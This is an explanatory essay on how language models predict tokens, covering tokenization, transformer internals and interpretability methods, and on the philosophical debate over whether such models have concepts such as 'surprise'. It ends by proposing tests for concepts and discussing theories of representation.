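# Next-token prediction and the concepts that language models express

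## What next-token prediction is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set by training on very large collections of text. These models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model takes some text and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call this repeated procedure autoregressive generation.

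Critics infer from next-token prediction that a language model handles only words and their usual neighbours, so when it writes the word "surprise", there is no concept behind it. Others reply that next-token prediction describes only a model's input and output, and leaves open what happens in between. Much of the dispute depends on details that the popular summary, "it predicts the next word", leaves out or gets wrong. For example, models predict tokens, which can be parts of words.

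### How text becomes tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the text reaches the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, began as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words had no entry for most rare words. The method starts from single characters, with a mark at the end of each word. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a body of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats these steps for a chosen number of merges, which is its only setting.

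"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" includes a short program that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols. Its toy dictionary contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" occur together nine times, so the first merge makes "es" (ties go to the pair the program counted first). The next two merges make "est" and then "est" with an end-of-word mark. After ten merges, the two most frequent words, "newest" and "low", are single symbols. "Widest" still consists of "wi", "d" and "est" with the end mark, and "lower" consists of "low", "e", "r" and the end mark. The program chooses merges by frequency and doesn't use the words' meanings.

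Real tokenizers run tens of thousands of merges, and some, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-2, merge bytes instead of characters (*Between words and characters*, 2021). Tokenizers can split words in odd places. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness", dividing "happy" after its first letter. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models, and other models split it differently.

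Still, compression alone recovers many of the units of English. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) shows how the tokens for a passage of *Alice in Wonderland* change as a tokenizer's vocabulary grows. They go from letters to parts of words to words. With a vocabulary of 700 tokens, most were words, and the rest included fragments like "ion" and the phrase "she had". Compression does not recover "unhappiness", however, so a model has to combine those three pieces in its own layers to treat them as one word.

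### The probability of a text

A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to any whole text. For tokens x₁ to xₙ:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for every distribution over texts, including the distribution of a human author's sentences. It does not restrict how each factor is computed. A table of word counts and a system with a detailed picture of the world could both supply the probabilities, so the formula alone does not show which one produced them.

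Training adjusts the weights to make real text more probable. The quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is the surprisal of one token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Surprisal measures prediction error and is not an emotion. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) splits the average loss into the entropy of the text itself, which no model can reduce, and the gap between the model's distribution and that of the training data, which training can reduce.

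An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a word in pieces. Suppose the text so far is "She could not hide her", and the model gives "un" a probability of 0.02. Once "un" is in place it gives "h" 0.10, and after "unh" it gives "appiness" 0.95. The probability of the three pieces together is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.0019

and their surprisals, with natural logarithms, are 3.91, 2.30 and 0.05, which add up to 6.27. Almost all the uncertainty lies in the first two tokens. The last and longest piece is close to a formality.

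Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens does not always give the exact probability of the word. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, explain that many tokenizers, including those of the GPT family, mark where a word begins but not where it ends. After "She saw the", the token "mark" may be the whole word or the start of "marker". If the token has a probability of 0.010 and a new word follows it 70 percent of the time, the word "mark" has a probability of about 0.007. (The full correction also divides by the probability that "the" was complete.) Pimentel and Meister found that many studies of human reading had omitted this step. Applying the correction changed the measurements by a statistically significant amount but did not change the conclusions.

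### One step through a transformer

Most current large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Given the same unfinished sentence, the model first looks up a fixed vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding. At this stage, "hide" has the same vector whether it means "conceal" or "animal skin".

The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a Llama-style model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

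A layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions. For each position it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It then compares the query at position t with the keys at t and at every earlier position, and turns the matches into weights:

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ / √d), with s and r running from 1 to t

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The layer sums the values using these weights, applies a further linear step, and adds the result to the stream at t. Each layer runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel. The position of "her" can thus receive information from "hide" and "not", but no position can receive information from a later one. The feed-forward part of the layer works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, and also adds its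 result to the stream.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, which converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every token gets a probability above zero. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

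After the network outputs those probabilities, an ordinary program outside the network picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable one. The two steps repeat until the program picks a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes.

### What passes from one step to the next

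Each generation step outputs one visible token, but it also passes on internal states. The network computes a state at every position in every layer, and attention at later positions uses the earlier states. The network also computes a next-token prediction at every position, although generation uses only the last. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students and found that this confused them.

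In practice the software stores the keys and values of all past tokens, at every layer, in what engineers call the KV cache. Each new token adds its own keys and values to the store and attends to everything already there. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes the process as

(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the latest token, h the cache and o the output vector from which the next probabilities come. Two things enter each step, the token and the cache. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, accordingly describe the transformer as a recurrent network, the older design that carries a memory from step to step, with a memory of unlimited size.

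The cache holds only information that the text and the weights already determine. If a program deleted the cache before every step, the network would compute the same keys and values again and make the same predictions, only more slowly. The cache stores the results of earlier computation on the text, such as which sense of "hide" the text uses.

Later positions also have limited access to what earlier positions compute. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses notation in which layer k at one position takes as input what layer k − 1 produced at that position and earlier ones. No layer takes the top layer's output as input, so that output affects later steps only through the token that the program draws from it.

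Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) show in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* how much the earlier states can matter. They gave small two-layer transformers a stream of random numbers. In the simplest version of the task, the correct output at each step was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, so the sine of the current number was of no use until later. The normally trained network still computed it immediately and stored it, and its error was 0.0074. When Wu and colleagues blocked the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier states, the error rose to 1.26, no better than answering zero every time.

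That task was built to reward storage, and language rewarded it much less. GPT-2's performance fell little under the same restriction, and Wu and colleagues concluded that in small models the states that help predict the present token mostly happen to help predict later ones too. Performance fell more in bigger models, such as one with 2.8 billion weights. These results concern why the useful states arise, but later steps use them whether or not they were formed for that purpose.

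### What post-training adds

The training described so far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text. Developers then train the model further, usually starting with prompts paired with good answers and still using cross-entropy loss. Many go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a scoring system gives each one a number. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a check such as running code or comparing an arithmetic answer with the known result. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored well and lowers it for the others. The goal is to find weights that maximise the average score R(y) over answers y that the model itself writes.

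After pretraining, a model's probabilities estimate how a text from the training collection would continue. During training with rewards, a token becomes more probable because answers containing it tended to score well, and there is no given next token to match. The model still generates text with one softmax and one draw per token. The term "next-token predictor" therefore describes how the model writes, but only part of how it was trained.

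Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems to see whether a model becomes more likely to be right as it grows more certain of its answer while writing out its reasoning. In models with only pretraining, growing certainty did not reliably go with a greater chance of being right. Post-training generally strengthened the link, though the link could weaken again on problems too hard for the model.

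### Tools for looking inside

Finding out what the internal states contain takes special methods, the oldest of which, static word embedding, predates transformers. It gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text, so that words with similar neighbors get similar vectors. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings, which Zimmerman and colleagues trace to the linguist Zellig Harris. A static embedding ignores the context of a particular sentence, so "bank" gets the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution. This makes the method a useful baseline, because finding something in a language model that a static embedding already captures is not evidence that the model contains anything more elaborate.

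A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activations, the numbers in its internal states. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a common version, which computes the probability that the property holds as σ(w · x), where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe may have learned the task by itself.

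The logit lens applies the unembedding to the state at a middle layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped there. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that a refinement, the tuned lens, first learns a correction for each layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer 20 state at "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This too is evidence only that the information is present at that layer, since later layers may overwrite what the lens picks up.

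Sparse features come from a second network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can recognise. A transcoder uses sparse features to imitate the output of a whole feed-forward layer, which lets researchers trace how one feature feeds into another. A feature that is active when a topic comes up shows that information about the topic is present in the model. A traced path is a hypothesis about how the model uses that information, which researchers test by changing the feature and observing the output.

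Activation patching makes such a change directly. Lincroft and colleagues used a second sentence, "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". When they copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the run on this sentence, the model's completion changed to "Paris", so the later layers do use information in the copied state. If the completion had stayed the same, the relevant information might still have been at another layer or position.

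Steering adds a direction v to the activations, changing x to x + αv, where the researcher chooses both v and the strength α. If the output shifts in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect. This is weaker evidence about how the network normally operates than it looks, because a large α can push the network into states that no ordinary text would produce. Patching at least inserts a state that the model itself computed, though in a different context.

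## The argument that a token predictor has no concepts

The statement that a language model predicts the next token can refer to how developers trained the model, what it outputs, or what happens inside it between input and output. The statement is most clearly true of training and output, but whether a model has the concept of surprise is a question about what happens inside it.

### Three meanings of "it predicts the next token"

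Training a network to predict the next token does not determine what the network computes. Rofin and colleagues showed this by training small transformers on sequences whose first half was random and whose second half consisted of whichever tokens had been most frequent in the first. During the random half, knowing which token has been most frequent so far doesn't help to predict the next one, so an ideal predictor could leave the counting until later. Yet even during that half, a linear probe could read the most frequent token so far from the transformers' internal states.

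Rofin and colleagues give two reasons why training produces such states. First, errors at later positions shape the states at earlier ones, which is the effect Wu and colleagues tested. Second, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns where the result is useful will also run elsewhere. When Rofin and colleagues blocked both effects, the probes did substantially worse. Evidence from probes is enough here, because the training objective alone gives no reason to expect the information to be present.

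We can learn even less about a model's internal workings from its output. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up whatever the user types in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It could give the same replies as a thoughtful person. We therefore can't tell whether a system has concepts from the fluency of its text or from the fact that it produces text one token at a time. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that actual language models are not lookup machines, since they write text that wasn't in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise.

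Some facts about a model follow from its design. Millière and Buckner mention results from complexity theory that prove limits on what a transformer can compute, however it is trained. A sceptic who wants to rule out concepts before examining a trained model would need an argument of that kind.

### The argument in steps

Applied to a model that writes "surprise", the sceptical argument runs as follows:

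1. Developers trained the model to predict tokens.
2. The model outputs only tokens, one at a time.
3. Tokens are often meaningless pieces of words.
4. A system that learned from such units, and produces only such units, represents nothing above them.
5. So the reader supplies the concept of surprise, and the model has none.

The best-known source for this conclusion is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Older language models predicted each word from the few words before it, and their text soon became incoherent. Bender and colleagues grant that transformers write text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs, such as a series of questions and answers by OpenAI's GPT-3 about the Wagner mercenary group. But they argue that this coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", because people understand one another by inferring what the other person believes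 and intends, and they do the same with text from a machine that has no intentions. They call a language model a stochastic parrot, meaning a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms usually combine, with no reference to meaning.

Bender and colleagues' reasons for this view are different from premises 1 to 4. They argue that the training data contain only linguistic form, so the model has no access to meaning. Bender and Koller had made this argument the year before with a thought experiment about an octopus. Bender and colleagues also cite work in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that the models had been relying on them. Neither reason depends on next-token prediction, and the paper applies both to BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in hidden words using the text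 on both sides.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, treat parroting and token prediction as separate charges. A parrot mimics sounds without predicting words, but a mechanism that predicts words could, at least in principle, use their meanings to do so. The two charges need separate answers, and showing that a model does more than predict tokens does not show that it is sensitive to meaning.

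### Which premises hold

Premise 1 is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training. Kelsey Piper makes this complaint in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She writes that next-token prediction is one stage of training and that the phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from a time when later stages were still new. Those stages can matter a great deal to users. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a study in which people preferred answers from InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on human feedback, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was only pretrained. According to the slides, this result concerns helpfulness on one set of prompts.

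The computer scientist Murray Shanahan replies in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) with the example of an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country admires and half despises. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a pretrained model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or an insult. If developers then train it on the ratings of people who favour neutral answers, it writes something like "well-known politician". Shanahan argues that the model still represents a distribution over tokens, though a slightly skewed one. "Slightly" fits current models less well, because developers now also reward them for working code and correct mathematics, but the models still output distributions over tokens.

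A sceptic can therefore repair premise 1, without changing the rest of the argument, by saying that developers trained the model to predict tokens and then to write sequences of tokens that score well. But in his reply, Shanahan imagines an astronomical number of raters who start with a model that writes random tokens and, over geological time, reward it until it writes as well as a normal one. He concludes that the final product matters more than the process that made it. If he is right, the training history in premise 1 is weak evidence about concepts for either side.

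Premise 2 is true of text models, but very little follows from it. A novelist at a keyboard also outputs only characters, one at a time, and still has concepts.

Premise 3 is true of only some tokens. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and "un" and "able" mean something by themselves. Common words are often single tokens. Fragments like the "h" in "unhappiness" mean nothing, but the same is true of the letters in a printed book.

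Premises 1 to 3 describe the model's training, output and vocabulary, and only premise 4 connects these to the conclusion, which is about what the model represents. Premise 4 is also the least obvious of the four. If it held generally, a network that receives only pixels could not represent an edge or a face. An early language model also counts against it. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes a model by the researcher Alec Radford that learned to predict the next character, a unit smaller than most tokens, in a collection of reviews. It came to track whether a review was angry or happy because that helped it predict the next character. Tracking a review's mood is less than having a concept of anger, but mood is a property of the whole review rather than of any single character.

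A sceptic could fall back on a narrower premise, that the model represents patterns in text and nothing that the text is about. This is close to Bender and colleagues' own position. The narrower premise does not depend on the size of tokens or the order in which they arrive, so the sceptic would be giving up most of the original argument.

### What Shanahan's "engineering fact" covers

Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan as explicitly stating the view that language models are just next-token predictors. In *Talking About Large Language Models* he asks whether a model that solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than predicting the next token, and replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He describes the model as representing an "unimaginably complex" distribution, in which the most likely continuation of a reasoning problem is an attempt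 to solve it, rather than as pasting together pieces of its training text.

Shanahan uses this fact to argue for limits on how people talk about knowledge and belief. He says that someone who asks a model to complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. Shanahan also argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

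Shanahan also considers the objection that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve a richer description. He answers that no such mechanism can by itself be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model alone has no access to the world and no other standard to check its words against. This is a reason to withhold the word "belief", but a much weaker reason to withhold "concept", since a system could sort stories correctly by whether a character is surprised without being able to check any of them against the world. Shanahan says that he takes no stand on meaning. He treats a model's reasoning as something still to investigate, and writes that the only way to trust its arguments fully would be to reverse engineer the model and find a mechanism that follows the logic.

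Two years later, Shanahan rejected the reductionist reading of his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he wishes he had written that tasks demanding intelligence can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. When he denies that models literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. The word becomes more appropriate as developers add abilities to the system. For example, a simple chatbot cannot go over to a pot and check whether it is full of water, but a robot with a camera might. Shanahan's engineering fact therefore supports premises 1 and 2, but he does not offer it in support of premise 4.

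### From "a token predictor" to "just a token predictor"

Many popular versions of the argument replace premise 4 with the word "just". In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect examples such as "just autocomplete on steroids" and call the inference from "is" to "is just" a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill consists of linen and cotton fibres, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects that "just" also brings in claims without argument, such as that models only memorise or that they cannot cope with anything unlike their training data.

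Millière and Buckner describe a closely related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. It is to argue that because pretraining minimises prediction error, models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. Anyone who argues this overlooks post-training and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful sceptic, who adds the premise that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. They ask whether "everything" includes understanding and answering questions. If it does, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that there is no understanding to explain.

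The sceptic has a possible reply to this dilemma. Both sides accept that models write certain strings of tokens, so a sceptic could claim, without assuming anything about understanding, that word statistics explain all those strings. That claim would need support, and Cappelen and Dever say that, as far as they know, nobody knows how to show that statistical prediction accounts for all of a model's relevant behaviour. Even a successful explanation might not show that models have no concepts, just as a complete physical account of how a banknote folds and burns would leave out its value without showing that the value isn't real.

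*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a more modest reply to defend its findings about how a model's answers vary. A thermostat's response to temperature is real and measurable, even though the thermostat is "just" a strip of two metals that obeys physical laws. Similarly, token prediction explains how a pattern in a model's answers comes about without making the pattern less real. The paper claims no cognition for the model, and the comparison would not support such a claim, since nobody credits a thermostat with the concept of warmth. The objections to "just" remove a bad argument against concepts in language models but give no reason to think the models have them.

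### Functions that change

Grzankowski and colleagues try to show that models are more than token predictors. They begin by asking why people who reduce a model to a token predictor don't reduce it further. A model's internal operations are arithmetic on lists of numbers, so one could equally call it just a number cruncher. They argue that hardly anyone does because developers optimised the arithmetic for predicting tokens, which gave it the function of predicting tokens.

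Functions can change, however. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it by adding colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people now use it to loosen rust or as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed the basic product for those uses, and Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it remains just a water displacer. The test is whether a new use has guided further development. Developers train language models to answer questions, give advice and make jokes, so by this test the models resemble Play-Doh and have become more than token predictors.

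The argument shows what a language model is for, but not what it represents. Play-Doh became a toy without acquiring any representations. Similarly, a developer could tune a simple table of word counts until its answers pleased customers, and the table would have a new function but still no concepts.

In a second argument, Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first is good at questions about no-hitters of the 1970s and bad at questions about whisking eggs. That is correct, but a sceptic can attribute the difference to the texts each model learned from. Two tables of word counts, one compiled from sports pages and the other from cookbooks, would differ in the same way.

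Grzankowski and colleagues make a stronger case with a comparison from biology. According to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams introduced and Richard Dawkins popularised, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics answered that genes work as parts of genomes and organisms, which have their own organisation. A selfish genetic element, for example, can spread by copying itself while damaging the genome it belongs to. Biologists who consider only genes miss this conflict between gene and genome. David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which pass on copies, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed.

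In this comparison, tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. A model assembles a paragraph by predicting one token at a time, but an explanation that mentions only the assembly omits the structure that makes the paragraph a sensible answer. Grzankowski and colleagues also point to a formal similarity between reinforcement learning and natural selection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each successful response gains weight, which makes it more likely. The same model describes natural selection if the weights represent the shares of different types in a population.

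This counts against premise 4, because it gives a reason to expect structure above the level of the token in anything that writes coherent paragraphs. But Grzankowski and colleagues describe that structure as a network of associations among tokens, which captures syntactic and "(possibly)" semantic structure. They set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning, so a sceptic about concepts could accept their whole conclusion.

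### Levels of optimisation and the line-break example

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that some readers of Piper's essay confuse levels of optimisation when they think that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, which gave them brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, a brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. Yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither reproduction nor the next sensation. AI companies likewise chose next-token prediction as a way for models to learn, and the mechanisms a model learns need not include anything like the thought "what will the next token be?".

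Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off", because evolution properly corresponds to the companies, and next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of its next input. He keeps the comparison because it is easier to follow, and it does show that an objective need not describe the mechanism it produces. It does not show that the mechanism contains concepts, since evolution also selected grass for survival and reproduction, and grass has no concepts. Alexander's further claim that the inside of a model probably looks like a model of the world needs other evidence, and he cites an experiment on line breaks.

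*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text should end. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made the model. Many training texts have a fixed line width, and a line break is itself a token, so placing one is plainly next-token prediction. The task is hard for a language model because it receives a list of token numbers and cannot see the page. In one test, lines were at most 50 characters long, and the current line contained the 42 characters "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

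Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The residual stream represents the total as a position along a twisting curve in six dimensions. This curve takes far fewer dimensions than giving each count from 1 to 150 its own, and it keeps the counts far enough apart to distinguish without the enormous values that a straight line would need. Some attention heads then rotate this curve against a similar one for the width of earlier lines, so that the two match when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this at different distances from the end of the line, and their combined results give the number of characters left. Later layers compare that number with the length of the word the model is about to write.

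Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the count. When they deleted the six dimensions from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the state for 42 characters with the average state for another number, they could change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

No single token in the example contains the information that the line is 42 characters long. The model computes the total from many tokens and uses it, so premise 4 is false if it means that the model represents nothing above the level of single tokens. The experiment does not refute the narrower premise that a model represents only patterns in text, because the length of a line is a fact about the text, unlike surprise, which happens to the people a text describes.

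## What would count as having a concept and not only a word

A sceptic can fall back on the claim that a language model represents only patterns in text, not what the text is about. Whether that is true of "surprise" depends on what the concept involves beyond the word and the words that usually appear near it. It also depends on what makes an internal state about anything, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

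### Word, use, concept and reference

The lexical form of "surprise" is a string of eight letters, or the token or tokens that encode it. Its use is the pattern of its occurrences among other words. It often follows "to my", precedes "party", and appears near "unexpected" and "gasped". The concept is what "surprise", "astonished" and "taken aback" have in common. Someone who has it can tell when a person is surprised and when she isn't, and can infer that a surprised person did not expect what happened. The reference of "surprise" is what the concept applies to in the world, the occasions on which somebody is surprised.

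These four things do not always correspond one to one. "Bank" is one form with two concepts. "Surprise" also has more than one sense: "Her surprise was obvious" is about an emotion, while "Her surprise was in the fridge" is probably about a cake. "Astonished" and "taken aback" are different forms for nearly the same concept. A story can also describe surprise without any of these words, as when Mara unlocks her dark flat, the lights come on, forty people shout, and she drops her keys.

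Concepts don't correspond one-to-one with the things they refer to, either. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, repeat the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example that "morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, though people once thought of them as two different things. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet people can reason about why nobody will build one. Mara doesn't exist, so no actual surprise corresponds to her story, but a reader who has the concept of surprise still applies it to her, and doesn't have to feel surprised to do so.

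### Five tests

Whenever a model seems to have a concept, the rival explanation is that it has only word associations. A system that could only store how often words occur near one another, perhaps as static word embeddings, and add up and compare those numbers would do better on tests for concepts than one might expect. Each test therefore needs a control for word associations.

An obvious test is whether some internal state is active when the concept applies but the word is absent, as in the story about Mara. A model might pass this test through word associations alone, because sudden lights, shouts and dropped keys often occur in the same stories as the word "surprise". A fair control uses much the same vocabulary without the surprise. In the control, Mara has organised the party herself. She watches through the window as forty people turn off the lights, drops her keys into her bag and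 waits for the shout.

The state should also differ when one word has two senses. A static embedding fails this test because it gives "bank" a single vector. A system that also adds up the neighbouring words will usually pass, since "loan" suggests the financial institution and "river" the waterside. But it fails when most of those words suggest the wrong sense, as in "After a day on the river, the fisherman walked to the bank, but it had closed at four". A reader can tell that this bank is the financial institution because the side of a river doesn't close.

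A stricter test changes the meaning while barely changing the wording. "Nobody had told Mara about the party" and "Somebody had told Mara about the party" differ in one word, and neither word has much to do with surprise. "The cat surprised the dog" and "The dog surprised the cat" contain the same words, so a system that ignores word order can't tell which animal was surprised. A system that stores longer sequences could still have learned that "nobody had told" tends to come before a surprise. Using many wordings, including some unlikely to occur in the training data, makes that explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

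The tests so far show only that a state is correlated with surprise. If the model has the concept, changing that state should also cause fitting behaviour across different tasks. For example, if researchers steer the model towards surprise while it reads a neutral version of the story, it should write that Mara gasped and also answer "no" when asked whether she was expecting guests. A direction that only made "surprised" and related words more probable could lead the model to write that she gasped. It would not explain the "no", which is a common word with no special connection to surprise.

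Finally, it must make sense to call the state wrong. Suppose the model reads the version in which Mara organised the party, and the state becomes active anyway. If the model then writes that she was astonished, and stops doing so when researchers suppress the state, the mistaken state explains the mistaken sentence. But a word-association system can also produce a wrong sentence because one of its numbers is too high, and correcting the number would correct the sentence. Errors are therefore informative only together with the other tests. Calling the state mistaken also requires a standard for what it is supposed to track.

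### When an internal state represents something

Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, but philosophers usually require more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can be true only if BERT has states that represent parts of speech and sometimes misrepresent them.

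Harding measures information as mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. Suppose half the stories in a collection contain a surprised character, so the uncertainty is 1 bit per story. If a probe is right for 90 percent of the stories with a surprised character and 90 percent of those without one, its answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The activations then carry at least 0.53 bits of information about surprise, and a better probe might extract more.

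Finding the information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also emphasises. Harding's test is to reduce the information about the property and leave everything else in the activations alone. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. This is hard to do cleanly because researchers don't know exactly how the later layers use the activations. Harding therefore requires the information to fall for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The same activations also carry information about many properties, so an intervention meant to remove surprise might remove suddenness too.

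Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation that uses grammatical number. A model is given a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly continues it with a plural verb. If a probe decodes "plural" from the model's activations, researchers shift those activations towards "singular" and change nothing else. If the model then writes a singular verb, there is some evidence that the original error came from a false representation of the subject.

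Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to two parts of Harding's account. Harding's criteria apply relative to one task, but a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Yetman therefore asks that a representation enable robust behaviour towards the thing represented, whatever the task. This supports testing a concept across tasks. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who uses an accurate map the wrong way round gets lost every time, and a driver who stays on the highways can manage with a map that gets every other street wrong. These cases show that researchers shouldn't infer misrepresentation from failure alone, but not that error is irrelevant, since the second map is still wrong about the other streets.

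A model could meet Harding's criteria for representing linguistic properties without having beliefs or concepts. For belief, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also requires coherence and uniformity, which Harding's criteria do not. Yetman leaves open whether the representations in language models amount to concepts, and whether they concern the wider world or only features of text. BERT, for example, could represent "waltzes" as a noun without any concept of dancing.

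### What gives a representation its content

People could still dispute whether a state that passes all five tests represents surprise or the kind of passage people write about surprise. Theories of content are accounts of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reviews the leading theories and argues that language models meet the main conditions of each. Its recurring example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

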